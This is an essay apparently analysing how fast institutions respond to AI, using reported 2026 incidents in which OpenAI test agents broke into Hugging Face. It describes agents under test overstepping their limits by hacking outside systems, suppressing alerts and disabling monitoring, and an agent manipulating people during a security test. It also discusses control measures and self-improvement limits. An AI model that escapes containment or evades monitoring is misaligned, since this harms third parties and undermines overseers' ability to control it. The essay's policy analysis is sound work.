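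The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, not just OpenAI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) describes an agent running on Anthropic's Claude that manipulated people during a permitted security test. If known methods are enough, several of the richest and most expert AI companies have been slow to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor's theory of slow adoption explains this delay well, but if companies also adopt safeguards slowly, the theory gives no assurance that the safeguards will be ready in time.

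IAPS, a policy institute, calls the break-in a "clear warning shot" in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* and expects more significant incidents. It wants governments to regulate internal deployment, meaning the use of a model inside the company that built it. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, regards the break-in as the first cyberattack that AI conceived, designed and carried out.

### What happens to the deployment premise

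Poor containment explains this break-in well, but the incident is still a problem for the premise of slow uptake. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* presents that premise as important because deployment gives people, organisations and governments many points at which to intervene. Before this attack, only the developer could intervene. The agents didn't need a hospital's approval, a regulator's licence or a firm to reorganise around them, so even much slower uptake would not have made Hugging Face safer.

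The premise could be defended by defining deployment more broadly. OpenAI was running the agents on real computers with real tools, and one of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, is also on sale. But Greenblatt estimates that this model accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. Most of it came from a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release and that only a few of its staff used. If switching on such a prototype counts as deployment, the premise is true but no longer implies that institutions will have time to adapt, since a company can do this in an afternoon.

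Testing may be more dangerous than release for some abilities, because a company that wants to know how much harm a model could do has to run it with fewer safeguards than the released version will have. Companies need these tests to design the safeguards and can't give them up, so the test environment has to be more secure than the released product.

According to Platformer, the Trump administration had required American companies to limit their models' hacking abilities before releasing them. This requirement did not restrain the agents inside OpenAI. It also kept Hugging Face from using the leading American models to defend itself, so the company had to use Chinese ones. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access to its programme for security defenders.

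The premise still holds for harms that require customers to adopt AI, such as job losses or bad medical decisions, but it fails for harms an AI system can cause over a network, most clearly cyberattacks. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that they neglected pre-deployment risks. They also say they underestimated how fast hacking ability could improve because they gave too little weight to how unevenly AI abilities develop.

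The remaining defence of "AI as Normal Technology" is that warnings come while the harm is still small. That was true here, but partly by luck. The agents were trying to pass a test, so they looked for material about it. They had administrator access to systems that held much more, and neither OpenAI's controls nor slow adoption explains why they took so little.

### How long institutions took to find out

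Governments cannot adapt to failures they do not know about. Hugging Face's security team noticed the attack within days, but other incidents took longer to come to light. Kapoor and Narayanan note that details emerged only in September about OpenAI agents under evaluation that had attacked a software repository before the Hugging Face break-in and tried to upload malicious software.

Millar (2026), in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*, records Google's announcement on 18 September that its Gemini models had hacked into three companies' systems in May, about four months earlier. These delays use up the time that early warnings are supposed to provide. They depend on whether the developer notices the incident and then tells anyone, and have little to do with how fast society takes up AI.

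Officials responded to the Hugging Face break-in once they knew of it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company had reported the attack to law enforcement. On 22 July, the day after OpenAI's admission, Fortune (2026) asked whether this was the "Three Mile Island for AI" that some experts thought politicians would need, a reference to the 1979 American nuclear accident. In late July the chip company Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to develop open security tools, which Platformer regards mostly as lobbying for open models.

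Next, in August, 15 states demanded more transparency from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* wrongly describes the experimental model as one that OpenAI had "released", which suggests how unfamiliar officials were with harm from an unreleased model. On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena. OpenAI and METR published their reports two days later. California opened an investigation in September, served its own subpoena on 30 September, and sued on 16 November.

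California accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance, a legal term for interference with rights shared by a whole community. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta calling the attack "entirely foreseeable". Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27. This is the most important allegation for anyone who relies on early warnings because, if it is true, the public had heard of only about a third of the incidents.

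Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified. OpenAI also pointed to its technical reports and stronger safeguards. But the complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Monitoring is central to OpenAI's plan for preventing another break-in.

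The suit came almost four months after OpenAI's admission. That is quick for a lawsuit, but California's motor vehicle department took Waymo off the freeways only two days after the company's last group of incidents. Waymo needs a permit to drive, but OpenAI doesn't need one to test a model, so the attorney general had to rely on broad laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. The state wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI, though a court could count differently. The state also wants a share of OpenAI's profits and binding orders to change its practices. The orders could matter much more than the fines, because they could govern how OpenAI tests models before anyone outside the company uses them.

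## How fast lawmakers responded in the EU and the US

California had to sue OpenAI under general laws not written for AI. Legislatures could write laws that fit AI better, and records show when they propose laws, when they vote on them and when the laws take effect, so their speed is the most direct measure available of institutional adaptation. The European Union (EU) started early with one comprehensive law. The United States has many state laws but no federal law on frontier models (the most capable ones).

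### The EU AI Act, from proposal to postponement

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses and places strict duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses borrowers. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it before ChatGPT existed. The European Parliament and national governments later added a chapter on general-purpose models, including those behind chatbots, according to the Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

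| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | The bans on some uses start to apply |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models start to apply |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes postponing the high-risk duties |
| May 2026 | Negotiators for the Parliament and national governments agree |
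| 29 June 2026 | The Council, which represents national governments, gives final approval |
| 2 August 2026 | The EU can enforce the rules on models; most high-risk duties had been due to start |
| 2 December 2027 | New start date for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | New start date for high-risk AI built into products |

The EU took 39 months to agree on the Act and bring it into force. Companies with stand-alone high-risk systems then had 24 months to prepare, but the postponement has extended this to 40. Makers of products that contain high-risk AI got one extra year. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* reported both new dates when negotiators agreed on them.

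The official reason for the delay was simplification. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council press release on the website of the EU's diplomatic service, lists the measure among ten packages that national leaders had requested to simplify EU law on subjects from farming to defence. Businesses worried more specifically that August 2026 was approaching without enough technical standards and guidelines to show them how to comply, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*. The EU had therefore fallen behind its own timetable, even though AI had not made the high-risk duties obsolete.

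Another law firm, DLA Piper, stresses that the EU has not suspended the Act, since its bans, duties and penalties all remain. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, sees this as a problem. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU has given itself more time without fixing this.

The postponement weakens one piece of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay lists the AI Act among the laws that enforce caution in high-stakes uses, but most of the Act's high-risk duties did not apply when the essay appeared and still don't. Some firms may have held back in anticipation of them, but otherwise the Act cannot explain why adoption has been slow so far.

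The EU has acted faster in other cases. It passed the postponement in seven months, five weeks before the old deadline. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports that the same amendment bans "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude images of people. The rules on general-purpose models, which lawmakers had added late, became enforceable on schedule, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). New systems that generate text, images, audio or video have had to mark their output as artificial since August 2026, and Lewis Silkin (2026) gives 2 December 2026 as the deadline for older ones. Rules for a few model developers seem easier to put into practice than rules for every employer and bank that uses AI.

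### American states and Congress

US federal AI policy changed direction before Congress passed any legislation, while the states continued to legislate. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, describes how President Trump's administration replaced President Biden's emphasis on managing AI's risks with an emphasis on winning a race against China.

| Date | States | Federal government |
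|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | | The administration publishes its AI Action Plan |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53, on frontier AI | |
| December 2025 | New York enacts the RAISE Act, on frontier AI | Trump signs an order aimed at limiting state AI laws |
| January 2026 | SB 53 and a Texas AI law take effect | |
| March 2026 | | The White House sends Congress recommendations for a law |
| May 2026 | Illinois passes SB 315, on frontier AI | |
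| June 2026 | | Two members of Congress publish a draft "Great American AI Act" |
| July 2026 | | Members introduce the first version of the FRONTIER Act |
| September 2026 | | Six AI companies sign a voluntary accord at the White House |
| November–December 2026 | California officials propose stronger rules | Members present three stronger bills |

By the end of 2025, *AI Law Center* (2025), a tracker run by the law firm Orrick, listed more than 160 state AI laws. This total is a poor guide to how well the states have prepared for powerful AI, because it covers subjects such as deepfakes and government use of AI, and the laws due to start in 2026 include general privacy laws such as Nebraska's.

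The few state laws on frontier models borrow from one another. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. New York's governor proposed replacing the RAISE Act's text with SB 53's, according to Transformer's *We’re in the dumbest timeline*, and then signed a version close to SB 53. Global Relay's *Illinois imposes transparency and safety standards on frontier AI* (2026) calls the Illinois law the country's strongest framework so far. That law followed a year in which opponents of regulation fought hard to prevent federal action, as Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* recounts.

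Colorado's 2024 law was broader and, like the EU's, covered high-risk uses such as hiring and lending. The state postponed it in 2025 and revised key provisions in 2026 (Djuric, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence legislative efforts increase across the US*). Both broad laws were delayed, while the narrower laws on frontier models mostly kept to their dates. Two laws are too few to establish a rule, but the likely reason is that a law on hiring software affects thousands of organisations that can object or ask for more time, whereas a law on frontier models affects a handful.

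Congress has produced many AI bills but has not passed any of them into law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September 2026, but none had reached the House floor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) compares the three most serious proposals. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

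| Proposal | Main rule | Who tests the models |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Models must meet government safety standards before a company uses or releases them | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Independent organisations |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | No binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |

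The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable if their models take unintended actions against other people or companies, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. It is still a discussion draft, and the only one of the three with a Republican backer. The commerce secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months.

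The White House has moved faster than Congress by avoiding legislation. On 29 September, six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reads it as an instruction to "police yourselves". About two months after the signing, the White House's "SI Force" gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect make the administration's current approach to releases permanent, which suggests that some government approval already happens without a statute. But a president can drop such an arrangement as quickly as it began.

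### Five doublings before the rules start

Hashim and colleagues call 18 months "a very, very long wait" given the pace of AI. METR's time horizons, the length of task that a model completes half the time, give a rough measure of that pace. They double about every 3.6 months, so they would grow 32-fold in 18 months. A horizon of 27 hours would become 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work for a skilled person. At that rate, horizons would grow about 22-fold during the 16 months by which the EU postponed its stand-alone high-risk duties.

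This assumes that the recent trend continues, which nobody can promise. It also measures ability, and uptake has grown much more slowly.

| What grows | Increase over 18 months |
|---|---|
| Time horizons, if they double every 3.6 months | 32-fold |
| Time horizons, if they double every seven months, as they once did | About 6-fold |
| Share of American work hours that AI assists, late 2024 to 2026 | About 1.5-fold |

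If AI's effects follow uptake, the bottom row is the better guide and the 32-fold figure greatly overstates the problem. Effects do follow uptake for the systems covered by the EU's high-risk duties. Hiring software can treat an applicant unfairly only if an employer uses it, so the harm from a 16-month delay depends on how many more employers start using such software in that time. Better models might even make some of these systems fairer before the rules take effect.

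The frontier bills differ because they concern what a model could do in the hands of a few people, or inside the company that built it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no customers. For harms like that, growth in ability is the more relevant measure, although a model that can finish a task 32 times as long is not necessarily 32 times as dangerous. The power to halt a model would cover part of the gap, but if the evaluators inside the companies arrive only after 18 months, officials may not learn in time that they should use that power.

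The 18 months would also start only when the bill became law. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in the middle of 2027, most of it would apply from the end of 2028. For stand-alone high-risk systems in the EU, the time between the law's entry into force and its application is now slightly longer than the time lawmakers took to agree on it. An assessment of whether institutions are keeping up should therefore count both the time taken to agree on a law and the time before it applies.

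### Old laws, new bills and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor have several replies to the charge that law cannot keep up with AI. They argue that AI was never unregulated, because each sector's existing laws already apply to it. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they also point out that US state legislators introduced about 700 AI bills in 2024 alone.

The reply about existing law is strong where AI enters an activity that regulators already supervise. California, for example, did not need a new statute to take Waymo off its freeways. The reply is weak for new activities, such as running thousands of hacking agents to see what they can do. The number of bills is even weaker evidence. Most bills fail, and 700 proposals show that legislators are interested in AI, not that they can agree. The 11 federal bills that got through committee, for example, then stalled.

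Narayanan and Kapoor's better answer is resilience. A rule that sets limits for a particular kind of model can go out of date when developers change their methods. A duty to report incidents does not require lawmakers to know in advance what will go wrong, so it stays useful as the technology changes and helps them write the next rule. If governments adopt such measures early, the pacing problem matters less. Three of the measures that the essay recommends are now partly in force:

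| Measure | EU | US states | US federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Required for general-purpose models | Required for frontier developers in California and Illinois | Proposed |
| Incident reporting | Required for the most capable models | Required in California | Proposed |
| Whistleblower protection | Covers breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | Covers some frontier AI staff in California | Proposed |

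Federal lawmakers have proposed more than they have enacted. DLA Piper's *US Federal* describes reporting duties, mandatory outside audits and whistleblower protection in the draft Great American AI Act of June 2026. The draft also proposed to override some state laws, and it met early opposition. The following month, the first FRONTIER Act included incident reporting and audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Republicans and Democrats sponsored it together, so the delay does not come from a simple disagreement between the parties over the merits of such measures.

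A law can also be in force and still miss the event it was meant for. California's SB 53, as enacted, requires developers to report a loss of control if it causes death or injury. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, and it is doubtful whether it meets the second test. The law had been in effect for half a year by then, yet California now alleges that the public never heard of most of OpenAI's incidents. The early warnings Narayanan and Kapoor rely on are mostly incidents in which nobody has been hurt yet, so a reporting duty with a high threshold loses much of its value.

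Legislators can fix this, and California has started trying. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the state's November proposals include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies. It argues that people who have given up on policy because AI is moving so fast did so too early. The states' record is the best evidence for this. California's SB 53, for example, took effect about three months after the governor signed it.

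### Slowing the frontier instead

If lawmakers can't keep up with AI, the other remedy is to slow AI down. In June 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compares political institutions to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up.

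Amodei's first reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was the break-in at Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That forecast is his personal judgement, but he sees unreleased models.

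The plan has three steps, which countries and companies need not take in strict order:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
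- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and find ways to check that everyone complies.

Amodei also explains why a pause made little sense in 2023. Models then could not significantly act as agents or deceive anyone, so researchers would have had little to study. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the danger. The extra time would also let the public think longer about how to use the technology.

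A slower pace has a large effect because the growth compounds. If time horizons doubled every 7.2 months instead of every 3.6, they would grow five- to sixfold in 18 months instead of 32-fold. Halving the pace would help a legislature about as much as halving the time it needs to put a law into effect.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned the idea into an outline for legislation. The outline includes risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside companies and a "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Parekh reports that Anthropic already applies a version of this limit to itself. Amodei still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

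A speed limit on AI self-improvement has to be based on something measurable. Many proposals have used the amount of computing that goes into training a model, and SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. A limit on self-improvement is meant to restrain how much of the research AI does without people, which the size of a training run doesn't measure.

Narayanan and Amodei agree more about limiting self-improvement than their general views would suggest. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan expects people to remain necessary even if AI can do every research task that someone can specify, because the work between the tasks is hard to define. Narayanan thinks this bottleneck is good because it keeps people in control. Full recursive self-improvement could remove it, and Narayanan considers that a much more important and practical target for regulation than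 computing thresholds. The SAFE AI Act would let a regulator require companies to keep a set level of human oversight and to limit how fast capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow the regulator to ban fully automated AI research.

The strongest objection is about who would be in charge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning that race and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Limiting everyone's progress could protect the leader's position even if its motives were sincere. This is a good reason to put a regulator in charge, but a much weaker reason not to slow down. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk, who run competing companies, also responded favourably to the proposal.

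Others question the premises of the debate. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that AI safety should center on slowing progress to prevent one. Mowshowitz (2026), arguing from the opposite side in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

Extra time helps only if institutions use it. The EU gave companies and standards bodies two years to prepare for its high-risk duties, and then had to give them another 16 months. But slowing the development of frontier models would give institutions more time before attackers obtained stronger ones, which slow uptake cannot do. A school that takes a month to install a patch would benefit even if it never used AI.

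The immediate obstacle is political. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls in which 55% to 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, although each poll worded its question differently. Trump rejected slowing down in September, saying "whoever wins AI, wins". Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but they would need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house, to turn any of the three bills into law.

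## If uptake is fast, which risk conclusions still hold

Slow lawmaking does less harm if important uses of AI take decades to spread, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. If AI's abilities keep improving steadily but hospitals, banks, courts and utilities give it consequential work within a few years, the conclusions about accidents, races and gradual trust would weaken most, because they depend on somebody noticing a problem before most organisations have it.

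### A five-year law and a two-year spread

Economists often describe the spread of a technology with an S-shaped curve called a logistic curve. If *p* is the share of possible users who have adopted the technology and *t* is the time in years, then

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *m*)))

where *m* is the time at which half of them have adopted it and *r* is the growth rate. Rearranging gives ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *r*(*t* − *m*), so the logarithm of the odds of adoption rises by *r* each year. The odds are 1 to 9 at 10% adoption and even at 50%. Going from 10% to 50% therefore takes ln(9)/*r* years, or about 2.2 divided by *r*.

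Suppose lawmakers start work on a rule when adoption reaches 10%, and the rule takes effect five years later. The EU will take longer than that for most of its duties on high-risk AI systems.

| Growth rate *r* | Time from 10% to 50% adoption | Adoption when the law takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 years | 15% |
| 0.3 | 7.3 years | 33% |
| 0.5 | 4.4 years | 58% |
| 1 | 2.2 years | 94% |

The law arrives before half of possible users have adopted the technology only if *r* is below about 0.44. The harm done before the law arrives grows more slowly than *r*. A tenfold increase in *r*, from 0.1 to 1, raises total unregulated use over the five years by a factor of about 4.4, because both curves start at 10% and neither can pass 100%.

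Lawmakers could start earlier, but for a law to take effect at 10% adoption when *r* = 1, they would have to begin when only about one in 1,300 potential users had adopted the technology. Hardly anyone would know at that point what people would use it for. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay warns that regulation can lock in product and business categories too soon, but it also describes early rules that worked well. The Federal Aviation Administration regulated small drones in 2016, while the industry was still young, and the clearer rules led to a rapid rise in registered drones and certified pilots.

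The model is crude because it assumes that every potential user eventually adopts the technology, and it counts users without measuring how much they delegate to it.

### Why AI could spread faster than electricity

Scott Alexander, replying for the AI Futures Project, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones set the pace. A hospital that wanted a sepsis tool had to hold meetings, sign a contract, hire IT specialists and train its staff, but a doctor can have ChatGPT check a treatment plan without asking the hospital. Alexander, a doctor, does this regularly and reports that more and more colleagues do too. Alexander thinks AI fits easily into existing work because it is general and in some ways humanlike, so a lawyer can consult it much as they would a paralegal.

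Alexander also rejects hours of use as a measure of importance, since a single session could produce advice that changes national policy. The example is the US tariffs of April 2025, for which several popular chatbots suggested much the same formula that the government used, although the government denied having used AI. Uptake also doesn't have to wait for proof that a tool works. Alexander points out that programmers were adopting AI quickly even when one trial found that it slowed them down.

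*Lab vs. Life* adds two reasons to expect fast uptake. Earlier technologies required firms to reorganise jobs around them, but AI might adapt to the job. It could read a firm's procedures, connect its software and train its staff. Competition from start-ups, lightly regulated countries, or companies that ignore the rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws, could also force cautious firms to adopt AI too.

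AI might spread quickly even if old institutions never change, because new firms can replace them. This process is called Schumpeterian displacement, after the economist Joseph Schumpeter. Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) discusses an argument by the trading firm Citadel Securities that AI may improve itself without spreading any faster, because people and institutions are slow to adopt new things. But an insurer that never changes its habits won't slow the spread of AI for long if its customers move to one built around AI.

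Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such arguments often conflate any use with risky use. Alexander cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* cites an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The guide describes even these second opinions as a sensible use, because unreliable AI can still catch errors. Malpractice liability, professional codes and device regulation also discourage doctors from leaving decisions to a chatbot.

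The logistic model puts the rival evidence on one scale:

| Case | Change in share | Implied *r* | Time from 10% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| US doctors asking a chatbot for a second opinion | 11% to 12%, 2023–24 | 0.10 | 22 years |
| Electric motors in US factories | Under 5% to 78%, 1899–1929 | At least 0.14 | At most 16 years |
| US workers using generative AI | 33% to 45%, August 2024–May 2026 | 0.29 | 7.6 years |
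| Legal professionals using AI, cited by Alexander | 19% to 79% in one year | 2.8 | Under 10 months |

The top and bottom rows are weak evidence, because a one-point rise could be sampling error and a fourfold rise among lawyers in one year may partly reflect a change in who answered or what counted as use. The third row is sounder and suggests that workers are taking up AI about twice as fast as factories took up electric motors. But it counts any use at work, however trivial, so it does not show that consequential uses are spreading that fast.

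Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI can easily install itself. Narayanan reports that the accuracy of leading models rose dramatically over about two years, while their reliability improved by only five to ten percentage points. If an agent with 70% accuracy always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks, a firm could safely use it for those, but an agent that fails unpredictably 30% of the time on every task is almost useless for automation. But unreliability slows adoption only when buyers notice it, and hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis tool without noticing how often it failed.

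People have adopted AI agents especially quickly in software engineering, but Narayanan argues that even there the slow work of reorganising the industry has not really started. Writing and debugging code was only about a third of the job. Engineers still have to decide what to build and understand the result well enough to take responsibility for it. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman calling the pace "surprisingly slow" given what is possible, and Altman has little reason to understate demand.

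According to the guide, rivals in fields such as law and scientific research often use AI to outdo one another without much benefit to society. For example, if AI makes lawsuits cheaper to file, defendants need more lawyers. This is a good reason to expect modest economic gains, but it does not slow uptake. Firms still take on AI's risks when they adopt it only because their rivals have.

In a joint statement in Asterisk, Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the people who wrote *AI 2027* say they expect fairly gradual diffusion until AI can do virtually everything people can. Neither group therefore considers rapid uptake of steadily improving AI the most likely outcome. Rapid uptake is still worth considering, because both groups assume that industries will wait to adopt AI until they are convinced it is reliable.

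### Accidents and races when rules arrive late

Market pressure on unreliable products takes time, because customers leave only after a product fails and they learn of the failure. At *r* = 1, many firms would buy a product before its earliest users had found its rarer faults. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives examples of failures that developers missed in testing. Microsoft apparently did not expect its early Bing chatbot to misbehave in long conversations, and Google seemingly never tested its Gemini image generator on historical figures. Narayanan and Kapoor call it fortunate that neither use was highly consequential. Under fast uptake, firms could make similar oversights in consequential work.

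The conclusion about accidents still holds where a regulator already has the power to stop a product. California could take Waymo's cars off the freeways within days, and could have done so even if Waymo had grown ten times as fast. Liability law also applies from the start, although it compensates victims only after the harm, and they may struggle to prove that AI caused it. The conclusion is much weaker where preventing accidents requires a new law, because most users may have adopted AI by the time the law takes effect.

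Whether fast uptake is a race to cut corners depends on why it is fast. If hospitals adopt AI quickly because it is reliable and easy to supervise, the speed does little harm. But if they adopt it because a competitor has cut its costs, the fast uptake is the race that Narayanan and Kapoor want regulation to prevent. A rule introduced late would also be harder to apply than the broad AI laws in the EU and Colorado, because more organisations would already depend on the product.

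Military reliance on civilian AI makes the problem worse. Alexander notes that the US military depends on AI from companies such as OpenAI and Google, and had signed contracts worth $800 million with four of them by mid-2025. A government that fears falling behind a rival's military might therefore avoid restricting the civilian industry too. Fast uptake weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that regulation will end races more than it weakens their other conclusions, though the prediction still holds in sectors with strong existing regulators.

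### Can slow uptake increase the danger?

Misuse is different because defenders also need to adopt AI. The essay gives examples beyond software security, such as better screening for dangerous DNA sequences and detection of coordinated propaganda campaigns. Slow uptake of these tools increases the danger if attackers adopt AI quickly.

In the logistic model, if 10% of attackers and 10% of defenders use AI today, and attackers adopt it at *r* = 1 but defenders at *r* = 0.1, 94% of attackers and 15% of defenders will use it after five years. Raising the defenders' rate to 1 would close the gap. Both groups accept part of this argument in their joint statement in Asterisk, where they call the spread of AI through the economy generally good and say it may help defenders prepare for AI-enabled attacks.

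Faster uptake by both attackers and defenders is not always neutral. Suppose both adopt AI at the same rate, but defenders start two years later because they need budgets and approval. At *r* = 0.1, the gap between their adoption levels never exceeds 5 percentage points. At *r* = 1, it reaches 46 points. The total gap over all years is the same in both cases, but fast uptake concentrates it in a few very dangerous years. To avoid this, defenders have to start sooner as well as adopt faster once they start.

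Counting attackers also understates the problem, because one person with AI agents can attack hundreds of organisations. Nobody has good figures for the attackers' growth rate. The essay says researchers know strikingly little about how attackers use AI. It recommends measuring the balance between attack and defence in each field, instead of offensive abilities alone, and recommends that governments encourage defenders, such as software developers, to adopt AI.

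Downstream defences therefore remain preferable if uptake is fast, provided that defenders keep pace. Alexander objects that defence fails if both sides' AI systems are misaligned, since the systems might cooperate against their users. That danger depends on how well developers align and control their systems, and would exist at any speed of adoption.

Slow uptake also does harm outside security. The essay notes that governments are cautious about offering chatbots for questions about tax and welfare, so people ask commercial chatbots that are less accountable. Moving too fast can also do harm, as when New York City released a poorly tested chatbot that told businesses to break the law. Kapoor and colleagues criticise resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers. When a new system is safer than the one it replaces, delaying it allows accidents that it could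 have prevented.

### Shorter trials and gradual trust

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI system must do minor work reliably before anyone trusts it with major work. Alexander's counterexample is Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. In 2025, after an untested update, it called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abusive messages for hours. The company briefly took it down, and after it returned, millions of people kept asking it factual questions. The episode shows that a serious public failure need not lead to a long redesign, although answering questions on a social network is not the high-stakes work Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

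Fast uptake makes such failures more likely to reach important work because firms have less time for trials. Suppose an AI system has a fault that appears, on average, once a year in minor work. A two-year trial has an 86% chance of revealing it, and a three-month trial only 22%.

But fast uptake also means that many firms run trials at once. If 1,000 firms each tested the same system for three months, the fault would appear about 250 times, which is much more evidence than one cautious firm could gather in two years. The firms would benefit only if they shared their failures and could still stop the rollout, so compulsory incident reporting could replace some of the protection that slow uptake provides.

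More trials would not reveal a deceptive system, so people would have to rely on limits to its access. The essay predicts that firms will always be tempted to let AI handle larger tasks from start to finish, and it expects the resulting risks to act as a natural check. *Lab vs. Life* considers human supervision a choice, and people may abandon supervision as AI becomes more capable. A firm under pressure from faster competitors has a stronger reason to abandon it.

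Fast uptake greatly weakens the argument from gradual trust, but it weakens the argument from control only if competition leads firms to remove the controls. In their joint statement, the two groups agree that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that current systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres. A firm or government can follow those rules at any speed of adoption. Speed also doesn't affect whether catastrophic misalignment is speculative in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense.

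### Job losses and the pace of retirement

Fast uptake would worsen most systemic harms, and job losses are the clearest example. On a logistic curve with growth rate *r*, adoption rises fastest at the halfway point, when *r*/4 of all possible users adopt per year. That is 2.5% a year at *r* = 0.1 and 25% at *r* = 1.

If people work for about 40 years, roughly 2.5% of an occupation's workers retire each year. If AI eventually replaced every worker in the occupation along such a curve, then at *r* = 0.1 employers could avoid dismissing anyone, even in the fastest year, by leaving retirees' jobs unfilled. At *r* = 1, they would cut jobs up to ten times as fast as people retired.

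Few occupations are likely to disappear completely. Narayanan points out that radiologists have adopted AI enthusiastically and their number has grown, partly because cheaper scans increase demand. He also says that employment of translators has stayed roughly stable, though AI translation came close to human quality almost a decade ago. This conflicts with the 2025 essay, which listed translators among the few occupations with substantial job losses. Even if total employment does not fall, fast uptake leaves less time to adjust.

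Fast uptake strengthens Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that systemic harms are serious. It does not strengthen their claim that these harms matter more than catastrophic ones, because it also weakens the safeguards against major accidents and misalignment.

### Resilience with less time to build it

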